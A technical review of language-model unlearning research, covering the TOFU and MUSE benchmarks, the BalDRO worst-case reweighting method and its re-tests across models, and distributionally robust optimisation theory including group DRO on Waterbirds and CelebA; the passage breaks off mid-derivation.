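The main test is TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the biographies. When GPT-4 chose the details, it gave most authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with "echoes" and "tides", so the researchers specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning on this data. Producing the retrained model also takes little compute, since it needs only a fine-tuning run that leaves some authors out. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

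The three standard tasks remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which means 40, 200 or 400 questions. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a *truth ratio*, which compares five false answers with a paraphrase of the true one:

mean of P(false answer)^(1/length) / P(paraphrased true answer)^(1/length)

The ratio is near zero when the model assigns a much higher probability to the true answer than to false ones, and near one when the probabilities are similar. The paraphrase matters because a model might have unlearned only the exact wording used in training.

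*Forget quality* is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained model. The test finds the cutoff at which the two models differ most in how many questions have a ratio below it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models.

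With n questions and a largest difference of k questions, the exact p-value is

2 × [r(k) − r(2k) + r(3k) − …], where r(j) = C(2n, n − j) / C(2n, n)

and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 40 questions, differences of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 give p-values of 0.990, 0.919, 0.766, 0.579 and 0.405. No values in between are possible.

The companion score, *model utility*, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, with three measures each for retained authors, real authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that averaging would not hide low scores. If eight numbers are 0.7 and one is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.63 but the harmonic mean is 0.42. TOFU therefore has some protection against uneven results on the knowledge to keep, but it has no such protection for the knowledge to remove.

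### Results on TOFU

Shao and colleagues ran the 1% task on Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The third column below converts their forget quality scores back into the number of questions behind them. Extraction strength is high when the model needs only a short piece of an answer to complete the rest word for word.

| Method | Forget quality | Largest difference, out of 40 | Model utility | Extraction strength |
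|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0013 | 17 | 0.628 | 1.000 |
| Retrained model | 1.000 | 0 | 0.627 | 0.072 |
| NPO | 0.766 | 6 | 0.578 | 0.098 |
| NPO with BalDRO-G | 0.919 | 5 | 0.613 | 0.063 |
| NPO with BalDRO-DV | 0.990 | 4 | 0.582 | 0.059 |
| SimNPO | 0.405 | 8 | 0.564 | 0.085 |
| SimNPO with BalDRO-G | 0.579 | 7 | 0.565 | 0.063 |
| SimNPO with BalDRO-DV | 0.579 | 7 | 0.592 | 0.052 |
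| SatImp | 0.0013 | 17 | 0.534 | 0.204 |
| SatImp with BalDRO-G | 0.097 | 11 | 0.600 | 0.161 |
| SatImp with BalDRO-DV | 0.0068 | 15 | 0.548 | 0.452 |

Forget quality and utility rose in all six comparisons. With NPO, BalDRO-DV scored slightly higher on forget quality, but BalDRO-G improved utility more, recovering about 70% of what NPO had lost. SatImp with BalDRO-DV was a clear failure on extraction strength, which more than doubled, so the model became easier to prompt into reciting the answers it was meant to forget. The odd shape of SatImp's loss could be part of the reason.

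The p-values are a misleading guide to the size of the changes. SatImp's test statistic fell by 6/40, three times as much as NPO's, which fell from 6/40 to 4/40. Yet SatImp's p-value rose only from 0.0013 to 0.097, while NPO's rose from 0.766 to 0.990.

On the 5% task, which has 200 questions, forget quality was 0.628 for NPO alone, 0.713 with BalDRO-G and 0.965 with BalDRO-DV. These scores correspond to differences of 15, 14 and 10 questions. For SimNPO, forget quality rose from 0.466 to 0.713 with BalDRO-G and 0.865 with BalDRO-DV, as the difference fell from 17 questions to 14 and 12. On the 10% task, BalDRO-DV kept its advantage, while BalDRO-G improved little on the unweighted methods.

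### Two questions out of forty

A difference of two questions may not mean anything. Maini and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of Llama-2-7B models that had never seen the 40 questions. One pair scored 0.990 and another 0.766, the same scores as NPO with and without BalDRO-DV. The two models in each pair had learned about different numbers of other authors, which may have made them differ somewhat more. Even so, plain NPO was already about as close to the retrained model as one such model is to another. On the 5% task, a similar pair differed by 12 questions. NPO differed from the retrained model by slightly more, 15 questions, and BalDRO-DV by only 10, so the 5% result is better evidence of a real gain.

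The test also tends to make every method look better than it is. It assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model is likely to be hard for the other. The two sets of truth ratios therefore resemble each other more than independent samples would, and the p-values come out too high.

Tuning is another reason for caution. Shao and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and retain weights for each method, and report the best results. BalDRO-DV has an extra setting, β, for which they tried four values, so a full search would test four times as many combinations of settings for it as for plain NPO. With a score this coarse, the extra attempts alone could plausibly raise it by a question or two. The tables give single values with no spread across repeated runs.

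Tuning can have large effects on TOFU scores. Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent with a retain term for five epochs at one learning rate, and never got a forget quality above 0.01 on the 1% task with Llama-2-7B. In Shao and colleagues' table, the same method scores 0.579. That is a drop from at least 15 questions to 7, a much larger change than adding BalDRO to NPO makes. Better tuning probably accounts for a good part of this drop.

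The ranking of the baselines also varies between papers. NPO beats SimNPO in Shao and colleagues' results on both the 1% and the 5% task, contrary to *Simplicity Prevails*. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) put TOFU, MUSE and WMDP into one software framework and compared eight unlearning methods by ten measures. SimNPO came first, although they note limitations in the ranking procedure. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) had already reported a score of 0.99 on the 1% task for the chat version of Llama-2-7B, without a worst-case objective.

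### What forget quality cannot detect

A more basic problem is that forget quality barely changes when a model keeps a few of the answers that BalDRO is meant to remove. Suppose an unlearned model matches the retrained model exactly on 36 of the 40 questions and still knows the other four perfectly. Those four can change the number of questions below any cutoff by at most four, so forget quality is at least 0.990. With three surviving answers, it is at least 0.9999. On the 5% task, BalDRO-DV's score of 0.965 is compatible with ten of the 200 answers remaining fully intact.

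The test result also doesn't depend on which question has which truth ratio. If the unlearned model's truth ratio is too high on one question and too low on another, the errors can cancel out, as they did for the two pictures in the population test of membership. Although the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a maximum, it is taken over cutoffs rather than questions.

So BalDRO could have removed every hard-to-forget answer, or left several in place, with the same overall score. Shao and colleagues motivate the method with the perplexities of individual answers, but their result tables contain only aggregates, with no score for the worst-forgotten question and no mean over the worst tenth. Both would be easy to compute on TOFU, which supplies a graded truth ratio for each question and a retrained model for comparison. The natural measure would be how far each answer's score exceeds the retrained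 model's, averaged over runs before taking the maximum across answers.

The closest to such evidence is a set of responses to six forgotten questions from the 5% task. One question asks when an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, began writing. After plain NPO, the model produced a string of words beginning with "Blue", while both BalDRO versions gave fluent, false answers. This fits the claim that balancing prevents some over-forgetting.

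Another question is about the awards won by the invented author Hina Ameen. The true answer is a medal for discoveries in earth sciences. The retrained model made up a prize for religious literature. The model trained with BalDRO-G answered with an award for gemstone jewellery, and the one trained with BalDRO-DV with a "Geology Geek Award". Shao and colleagues count this as successful removal. But the question doesn't hint at rocks or minerals, so both models seem to have retained some of the information they were supposed to forget. The truth ratio might miss this, because it only compares the true answer with five specific false ones.

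### MUSE

MUSE uses real text. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models on BBC news articles published after August 2023 or on the Harry Potter novels. The retain sets are other news articles and pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki. The main measures are:

- Verbatim recall: give the model the start of a forgotten passage and score how closely its continuation matches the original.
- Knowledge recall: ask questions about the text and score how closely the answers match. The same score on the retain set serves as the measure of utility.
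- Privacy leakage: see how well a membership attack separates forgotten text from unseen text, relative to the same attack on a retrained model. Zero is ideal, a large negative value means under-forgetting and a large positive value means over-forgetting.

Both recall scores are averages of ROUGE, which measures word overlap between two texts. If the model perfectly recites one in a hundred of the passages it was meant to forget, that adds at most 0.01 to verbatim recall. An average is a reasonable choice for copyright.

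The table below shows the results on the news articles, again with Llama-2-7B. The last row comes from Lee and colleagues' own tests, and the other rows come from Shao and colleagues.

| Method | Knowledge recall, forget set | Verbatim recall | Knowledge recall, retain set | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.644 | 0.579 | 0.555 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | 0.328 | 0.202 | 0.560 | −4.7 |
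| NPO | 0.598 | 0.426 | 0.455 | −90.8 |
| NPO with BalDRO-G | 0.581 | 0.383 | 0.463 | −65.7 |
| NPO with BalDRO-DV | 0.575 | 0.393 | 0.459 | −69.5 |
| NPO with a KL retain term | 0.490 | 0.269 | 0.454 | −95.8 |

BalDRO improved every score, but not by much. NPO alone moved knowledge recall 15% of the way from the original model's score to the retrained model's, and BalDRO-DV raised this to 22%, so most of the targeted knowledge remained.

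The last row suggests that the retain term matters more. Lee and colleagues combined NPO with a term that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. That version forgot much more than either BalDRO version at nearly the same utility, though it did worse on privacy leakage. The original models score about the same in both papers, as do the retrained models, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but differences in training settings could also contribute to the gap.

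On the Harry Potter novels, BalDRO-DV reduced NPO's verbatim recall from 0.601 to 0.523 and its knowledge recall from 0.441 to 0.411, and slightly increased utility. The retrained model scores 0.145 and 0.303 on the same two recall measures. Results with SimNPO were mixed. On the news articles, BalDRO-G made both kinds of recall slightly worse, and BalDRO-DV changed privacy leakage from −99.9 to +100.4.

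Low recall can also mean that a model has lost knowledge it should have kept. In Lee and colleagues' tests, NPO without any retain term brought both recall scores to zero on both collections, but knowledge of the retain set also fell to zero. ROUGE has a further weakness, because an answer can share many words with the correct one without containing the fact. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the knowledge that TOFU's 10% task is meant to remove and 30 without it, then checked how well various scores separated the two groups. When they compared a random model from each group, the one with the knowledge had the higher ROUGE score only 79% of the time.

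### From invented authors to hazardous knowledge

Neither benchmark contains hazardous knowledge. The facts in TOFU are meant to resemble those about a private person who appears in a single article, and Maini and colleagues expect such facts to be easier to remove than facts about famous people. In both benchmarks, the model learns the targeted text through fine-tuning, and knowledge learned that way is probably easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. Utility rose in TOFU, but extra weight on the hardest facts could therefore do more damage when the target is weapons knowledge.

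Forget quality also measures similarity to a retrained model, a standard that suits privacy better than removing weapons knowledge. Like any reweighting method, BalDRO would miss an answer that the model gives only when the question is worded differently. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

In principle, BalDRO could be combined with RMU, which also produces a loss for each document. BalDRO-G would be easier to adapt because it uses only the order of the losses. The other version would need a different β, since the value of 2 that worked best on TOFU would not suit RMU's squared distances.

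## Where BalDRO overshoots or fails

BalDRO's advantage over plain NPO depends heavily on its settings. On TOFU's 1% task with λ at 1, Shao and colleagues got a forget quality of 0.405 at β = 1, 0.990 at β = 2, 0.766 at β = 5 and 0.579 at β = 10, compared with 0.766 for plain NPO. BalDRO can also push forgotten answers well past the level of a retrained model. In a small re-test, its benefit didn't carry over reliably to other language models.

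### How the result varies with β and λ

Shao and colleagues tried each β with four values of λ, the weight of the retain loss. The table shows their forget quality scores converted into the largest difference from the retrained model, out of 40 questions. Lower is better, and plain NPO scores 6.

| | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| β = 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
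| β = 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| β = 10 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Five of the sixteen settings beat plain NPO, four match it and seven do worse. Two models that have never seen the questions can differ by 4 or 6 questions, so a change of one or two means little. The jump from 4 to 8 when β drops from 2 to 1 is harder to dismiss, but β hardly matters at λ = 0.25.

Choosing β by forget quality requires a retrained model, so a developer removing weapons knowledge from a large model would need another measure.

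Shao and colleagues say that a small β concentrates too aggressively on the hardest examples, so that the answers no longer fade together. How small is too small depends on NPO's own setting γ. The NPO loss is (2 log 2)/γ for an answer that unlearning has not touched, and it approaches zero as the answer disappears. BalDRO-DV therefore gives an untouched answer at most

4^(1/(γβ))

times the weight of a removed one. The table shows this ratio, and the share of the weight that one untouched answer gets in a batch of 16 when the other 15 answers are gone.

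| β | Ratio, γ = 1 | Share, γ = 1 | Ratio, γ = 0.1 | Share, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 7% | 4 | 21% |
| 5 | 1.32 | 8% | 16 | 52% |
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 1,024 | 99% |
| 1 | 4 | 21% | about a million | nearly 100% |

With β at 2, BalDRO-DV reweights examples mildly if γ is 1 and comes close to a pure maximum if γ is 0.1. This comparison uses the largest possible ratios between example weights, but at γ = 0.1 a 30-token answer gets near the limit once each token is a quarter as likely as before. Shao and colleagues did not include γ in their search, so anyone who copies their β should also copy their γ.

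When one answer takes nearly all the weight, each update depends mostly on a single example and is noisier. Half-forgotten answers get almost no weight until the least forgotten one has caught up with them, and a short run can end before that happens. Forget quality then suffers, because it compares the unlearned model with the retrained model on all 40 questions.

### Membership scores far below one half

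Shao and colleagues also ran membership attacks on the unlearned models. Each attack ranks questions by how likely they are to have been in the training data. Its *AUC* is the probability that a random forgotten question ranks above a random unseen one, so an AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance. The simplest attack treats a low loss as a sign of training. The last column gives the AUC for an attacker who treats a high loss as the sign instead.

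| Model | AUC, low loss | AUC, high loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Retrained model | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| NPO | 0.468 | 0.532 |
| NPO with BalDRO-G | 0.463 | 0.537 |
| NPO with BalDRO-DV | 0.348 | 0.652 |
| SimNPO | 0.493 | 0.507 |
| SimNPO with BalDRO-G | 0.247 | 0.753 |
| SimNPO with BalDRO-DV | 0.177 | 0.823 |

Shao and colleagues describe the low scores as stronger suppression of the membership signal, which is fair if the attacker looks only for low losses. But after SimNPO with BalDRO-DV, the forgotten question has the higher loss in 82% of pairs, so an unusually high loss becomes a good sign that a question was deleted. By this measure, SimNPO alone was almost indistinguishable from retraining, and adding BalDRO made it much easier to distinguish.

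If there are 40 unseen questions as well as 40 forgotten ones, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.065. The score of 0.348 is then a little over two standard errors below 0.5, and 0.177 is about five below. Three related attacks also gave much lower scores when SimNPO was combined with BalDRO-DV, and two of the three did when NPO was.

Forget quality did not reflect the overshoot, and for SimNPO it even improved slightly with BalDRO-DV. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to true and false answers. This ratio stays the same if both probabilities fall by the same factor.

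Part of the overshoot probably comes from a stronger overall push to forget. NPO's multiplier and BalDRO-DV's weight both increase with p/p₀, so the weighted average of the multipliers is never lower than the plain average. In model A from the ten-question example, one answer is still at its original probability of 0.90 and nine have been reduced to 0.02. With γ at 1, NPO's multipliers average 0.139. BalDRO-DV with β at 2 raises this average to 0.214, a 54% stronger push against an unchanged retain loss. Lowering λ would also shift the balance towards forgetting, and Shao and colleagues tuned λ for plain NPO, so the stronger push is unlikely to explain all of BalDRO's gain in forget quality. But it suggests that a BalDRO run should stop earlier than an NPO run with the same settings.

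An overshoot is itself a leak when the data is private, but for weapons knowledge it matters mainly if it damages related knowledge. The utility scores on TOFU show no sign of such damage.

### DRO on the retain set

Shao and colleagues also applied DRO to the retain loss but found no benefit, which they attribute to the retain set already being balanced. Another possible reason is that a high retain loss does not reliably indicate damage. Suppose one retained question has a loss of 3 both before and after unlearning, while another's loss rises from 0.1 to 1.5. At β = 1, DRO gives the undamaged question 4.5 times the weight of the damaged one. Weights based on the *increase* in loss would instead favour the damaged question by about four to one. The experiment therefore does not rule out a benefit from a worst-case retain term that measures damage directly.

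### A re-test on five models

Shao and colleagues used Llama-2-7B for their main results. In *Evaluating BalDRO for LLM Unlearning*, a project for the AI safety course provider BlueDot, Ly compared NPO with and without BalDRO-DV on five models. Every run used TOFU's 1% task and β = 2.

| Model | Forget quality, without → with BalDRO-DV | Largest difference, out of 40 | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
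| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.054 → 0.990 | 12 → 4 | 0.573 → 0.675 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.405 → 0.165 | 8 → 10 | 0.483 → 0.553 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.990 → 0.097 | 4 → 11 | 0.555 → 0.532 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.003 → 0.029 | 16 → 13 | 0.332 → 0.453 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.001 → 0.001 | 17 or 18 in both | 0.000 → 0.448 |

BalDRO's clear success was on Llama-3.1-8B, where both scores rose sharply. The original result reversed on Llama-2-7B, where plain NPO matched the 0.990 that Shao and colleagues report for BalDRO-DV, and adding BalDRO-DV made the gradients explode. Ly blames short training and a limited search over settings, and warns against reading this run as evidence that BalDRO harms NPO.

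The weighting may have contributed to the instability. BalDRO-DV's weights sum to one, so the combined gradient can't be longer than the longest one in the batch. But if 16 gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their equal average is only about a quarter as long as each of them. When one example gets almost all the weight, the combined gradient is nearly as long as that example's gradient, so a learning rate that suits NPO may be too high for BalDRO.

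Ly suggests that the 1B model may have been too small to handle the extra pressure on the forget set. But the larger Llama-2-7B lost even more forget quality, so size cannot fully explain the loss.

On Mistral-7B, plain NPO destroyed the model's utility. The utility score is a harmonic mean of nine parts, so a single zero among them makes the whole score zero. BalDRO-DV prevented the collapse, but forget quality stayed near zero. Ly concludes that the model did not forget effectively, but over-forgetting can also lower forget quality, because that score measures distance from the retrained model in either direction.

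Utility rose on four of the five models. Ly credits this to a DRO retain objective, but the runs used an ordinary retain loss, so the cause is unclear.

Ly's table also lists a "gibberish rate" between 0.75 and 0.93 for every NPO and BalDRO run on these models. This may be a fluency score, where higher is better. Shao and colleagues report a fluency of 0.816 for NPO on Llama-2-7B, close to Ly's gibberish rate of 0.792. Ly's only sample answer, from a run with a gibberish rate of 0.925, is a fluent sentence with a false name.

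The re-test is weak evidence about any single model, because Ly used the same settings for all five and reports one score per configuration. BlueDot's *Evaluating BalDRO for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also labels the results preliminary. Still, with those shared settings, the effect of BalDRO ranged from eight questions better to seven worse, so a developer will probably need to tune it again for each new model.

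### Forget losses that already adapt to each token

Ly also combined BalDRO-DV with two other forget losses on Llama-2-7B. *Weighted gradient ascent* (WGA) multiplies each token's log probability by the token's probability p, so the updates weaken as the token becomes less likely. *Token-wise NPO* (TNPO) multiplies the log probability by NPO's multiplier, computed separately for each token. BalDRO-DV at β = 2 left forget quality unchanged at 0.579 with WGA and 0.766 with TNPO. Lowering β to 0.5 reduced forget quality with TNPO to 0.579.

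According to Ly, reweighting helps only when some questions are much harder to forget than others. TNPO already adjusts how strongly it unlearns each token, so once the token losses are added up, the questions differ too little for BalDRO to matter. For WGA, Ly suggests that the losses for all questions fall at roughly the same rate.

The TNPO results fit this explanation. All three of TNPO's reported scores were identical to three decimal places with and without BalDRO-DV, so the weights at β = 2 were probably almost equal. A β suited to NPO may have been too large for TNPO's smaller range of losses.

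As Ly writes the formulas, neither loss measures how much the model still knows, which is also a problem with SatImp. The table gives the loss of a single token that started at a probability of 0.9.

| Token's probability now | WGA | TNPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.095 | −0.105 |
| 0.1 | −0.230 | −0.461 |
| 0.0001 | −0.001 | −0.002 |

A worst-case objective gives the most weight to the highest loss, which here would be on the token that the model has forgotten most thoroughly. A smaller β would then make the weighting worse. This could explain the lower TNPO score at 0.5, although a drop of one question may be chance. A better design would calculate weights from the answer's probability and use WGA or TNPO only for the training step.

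### The worst of sixteen examples

Both versions of BalDRO identify the worst examples within each batch, and Ly's effective batch size was 16. The worst of 16 examples may not be among the worst in the forget set. If two answers out of 200 survive unlearning, 85% of random batches contain neither. BalDRO's weights still sum to one in those batches, so the extra weight goes to whichever forgotten answers have the highest loss.

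*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves that the worst-case loss within a random batch is, on average, no higher than the worst-case loss over the whole set, so computing it batch by batch can understate the tail. Suppose ten of 200 answers survive with a loss of 0.90 and the rest have a loss of 0.02. The worst sixteenth of the whole set has a mean loss of 0.724. The single worst answer in a batch of 16 has an expected loss of only 0.525, because 43% of batches contain no surviving answer.

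With one example per batch, the objective becomes the ordinary average, as Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*. Developers often build an effective batch of 16 from several smaller batches that fit in memory. If the program computes the weights within each smaller batch, the bias depends on the size of the smaller batches, not on 16.

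For CVaR at α with batches of n examples, Levy and colleagues show that the gap is at most a constant times

(range of the losses) / √(αn)

so halving this bound takes a batch four times as large. If the losses are spread out smoothly, the gap shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. The slower rate is the best possible guarantee for yes-or-no losses, and a forget set comes close to that case when most answers are gone and a few survive intact. BalDRO-G has some protection because its α is 0.5, which makes αn equal to 8 in a batch of 16. For the worst 5% it would be 0.8, too small for the bound to promise anything useful. *Drago*, a 2024 paper on faster DRO training, points out that for narrow tails the batch size the theory requires can exceed the full dataset, as *Drago* (2024) observes.

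The bias did less harm in Levy and colleagues' experiments than these bounds suggest. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks, and almost every batch size above 10 gave good results. The batch objective understated the worst-case loss about as much as the theory predicts, but the model that minimised it was close to the one that minimises the worst-case loss. One of their tasks mixed 600 typed digits into 60,000 handwritten ones, so about 90% of batches of 10 contained no typed digit. On this task, with a chi-squared penalty, training on batches of 10 never got within 2% of the best objective value, while training on batches of 50 did. Rare survivors in a forget set resemble the typed digits, so a batch of 16 could well be too small for them.

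### Correcting the bias

Mehta and colleagues store the most recently computed loss of every example in a table and use all of them to calculate the weights. The losses take up almost no memory, but the full algorithm also stores a gradient for every example. That would be 280 billion numbers for 40 questions and a model with seven billion parameters. A developer could use the loss table alone, but some of its entries would be out of date, and losses change quickly during unlearning. The proof that the full algorithm converges also assumes convex losses.

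Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, change the objective instead. They replace the formula behind BalDRO-DV with a close approximation,

t + (β/ρ) × mean of log(1 + ρ exp((loss − t)/β))

where training adjusts the threshold t along with the model. The approximation is an ordinary average over examples, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Each example gets its weight by comparison with t, which reflects the whole forget set, and not with the 15 other examples in its batch. When a batch contains no survivors, all its weights can be small. The positive number ρ caps an example's weight at 1/ρ times its equal share, and as ρ approaches zero the minimum over t approaches the original objective, up to a constant.

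Gladin and colleagues tested this on a linear model of California house prices with 20,640 records. Their method typically reached a lower worst-case objective than the per-batch method with batches of 10 or 100, and a similar one with batches of 1,000. The correction adds another setting to tune, ρ. A value of 0.001 worked best, while at 0.1 the approximation was too rough and at 0.00001 training was slow.

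The threshold formula for CVaR is also an ordinary average, so BalDRO-G could avoid the bias in the same way. The guarantees that Levy and colleagues compare suggest that this approach needs more gradient computations when α is small.

A developer needs none of these corrections when the forget set has only 40 questions, as in TOFU's 1% task, because the program can compute all 40 losses before each update and calculate the weights from the full set. This adds a forward pass over the forget set at every step, which takes a lot of compute when the set contains thousands of documents.

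## Bird photographs and group DRO: when worst-case training changes nothing

Better estimates of the worst-case loss are useful only if minimising that loss gives a different model from minimising the mean. The two often give the same result when a model is large enough to fit every training example. In the best-known experiments on group DRO, models trained with either objective classified only 41.1% of the rarest group of celebrity photographs correctly. The worst-case objective did better only when the researchers kept the models from fitting their training data perfectly. A later theorem explains this result and suggests that reweighting a forget set does little to remove knowledge that only questions outside the set would reveal.

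### Rare groups in three datasets

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) chose tasks with a shortcut that works for most examples and fails for a few. For the first task, they built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a model can score well by looking mostly at the background.

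Each combination of bird and background is a group. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) and *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) list the sizes of the smaller groups, and the largest group contains the rest of the 4,795 training images.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
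| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The second dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the model classifies the person's hair as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. The third, MultiNLI, has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nothing". The rarest group has 1,521 pairs, in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

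Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a standard image network, ResNet50, on the photographs and the language model BERT on the sentences. They trained each model once with the average loss and once with group DRO. Their group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for every group, raises the weights of groups with high losses at each step, and updates the model on the weighted loss. Training times for the two methods differ by less than 5%.

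They compared the two objectives under three training regimes. In the standard regime, training continued until the models fitted the data, which meant 300 passes through Waterbirds and 50 through CelebA. The second regime added a penalty on the size of the network's weights, at 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The third stopped early, after one pass for the image networks and three for BERT. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

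| Regime | Dataset | Training set, average | Training set, group DRO | Test set, average | Test set, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
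| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

In the standard regime, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and improved it by less than a point on MultiNLI. With a strong penalty or an early stop, it gained between 12 and 79 points. These gains were barely visible in accuracy over the whole test set, which never differed by more than three points between the two objectives.

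Under the average objective, the penalty alone made accuracy on the rare groups worse. Accuracy on waterbirds over land fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. A penalised network can't fit every training image, and getting all 56 waterbirds over land wrong lowers average training accuracy by only 1.2 points. Group DRO prevents this because it minimises the loss of whichever group does worst.

A strong penalty on BERT gave similar or worse results than no penalty, so for MultiNLI only early stopping worked.

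### The Waterbirds exception

Waterbirds in the standard regime does not fit the pattern. Both models classified every training image correctly, but the group DRO model scored 76.9% on the worst test group and the average-objective model only 60.0%. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two objectives as performing similarly and do not discuss the difference. The test set has 642 waterbirds over land, so each model's standard error is about two points, and the choice of test images cannot explain a 17-point gap.

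One possible reason is that a model with 100% accuracy can still have some loss. The usual classification loss keeps shrinking as a model grows more confident, so the weights can keep influencing a network after it gets every label right. Chance differences between training runs may also contribute, since 56 images is a small sample. Whatever the cause, a perfect fit to the labels doesn't guarantee that the two objectives produce the same model.

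### Fitting a group and generalising to it

If no loss can be negative and some model brings every training loss to zero, the average and worst-case objectives have the same minimisers, because the mean and the maximum are each zero exactly when every loss is zero. The same holds for any weighted sum that gives every example a positive weight. Unlike the result on yes-or-no losses, this argument also covers graded losses.

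That leaves the difference between training and test performance, which Sagawa and colleagues call the *generalisation gap*. On CelebA in the standard regime, the model trained with the average objective scored 100.0% overall on the training set and 94.8% on the test set, a gap of about five points. For the worst group, the gap was 59 points. Group DRO could not reduce it because it optimises only training losses, which were already close to zero.

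A strong penalty narrows the gap for every group, but not equally. On Waterbirds with group DRO, accuracy still fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding a handicap to each group's training loss:

training loss of the group + C / √(number of examples in the group)

With C at 2, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds over land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds over land. The small group can then have the maximum adjusted loss even when its training loss is no higher. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

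A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. After tuning all methods for worst-group accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues got these scores on the worst test group:

| | Average objective | Equal weight per group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal weights captured most of the benefit on the photographs but none on the sentences, where they seem to have given the rare group too much weight and the others too little. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a small non-convex problem in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weights produce a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

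All of these results depend on group labels, both for training and for choosing when to stop, but the labels need not be exact. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced CelebA's gender label with a label for wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still scored 78.9% on the worst of the original groups. This suggests that a rough division of questions into topics might be good enough for weapons knowledge.

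Later work also finds large gains from robust training when models don't fit the training data perfectly. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained only the last layer of networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with ordinary training, while the robust methods averaged between 63% and 95%. In one test on a training set of 800 examples, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost zero to about 50%, but lowered it on the majority groups.

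### Why the weights drop out

Two objectives with the same minimisers may still produce different models, because a large network can fit its training data in many ways and the weighting could in principle affect which fit it reaches. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that under certain conditions it does not. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means training on the plain average.) Their theorem covers any method that gives each example a weight, even if the weights change at every step. CVaR, group DRO and the KL version of DRO are all such methods.

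A very small linear model is enough to see how the proof works. The model has three weights and predicts by multiplying each input number by the matching weight and adding the results. It starts at (0, 0, 0) and trains on two examples:

- input (1, 0, 0), target 1
- input (1, 1, 0), target 3

Any model of the form (1, 2, c) fits both examples exactly, whatever the value of c. With squared loss, each step of gradient descent changes the model by

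−(learning rate) × sum of (example weight × error × input)

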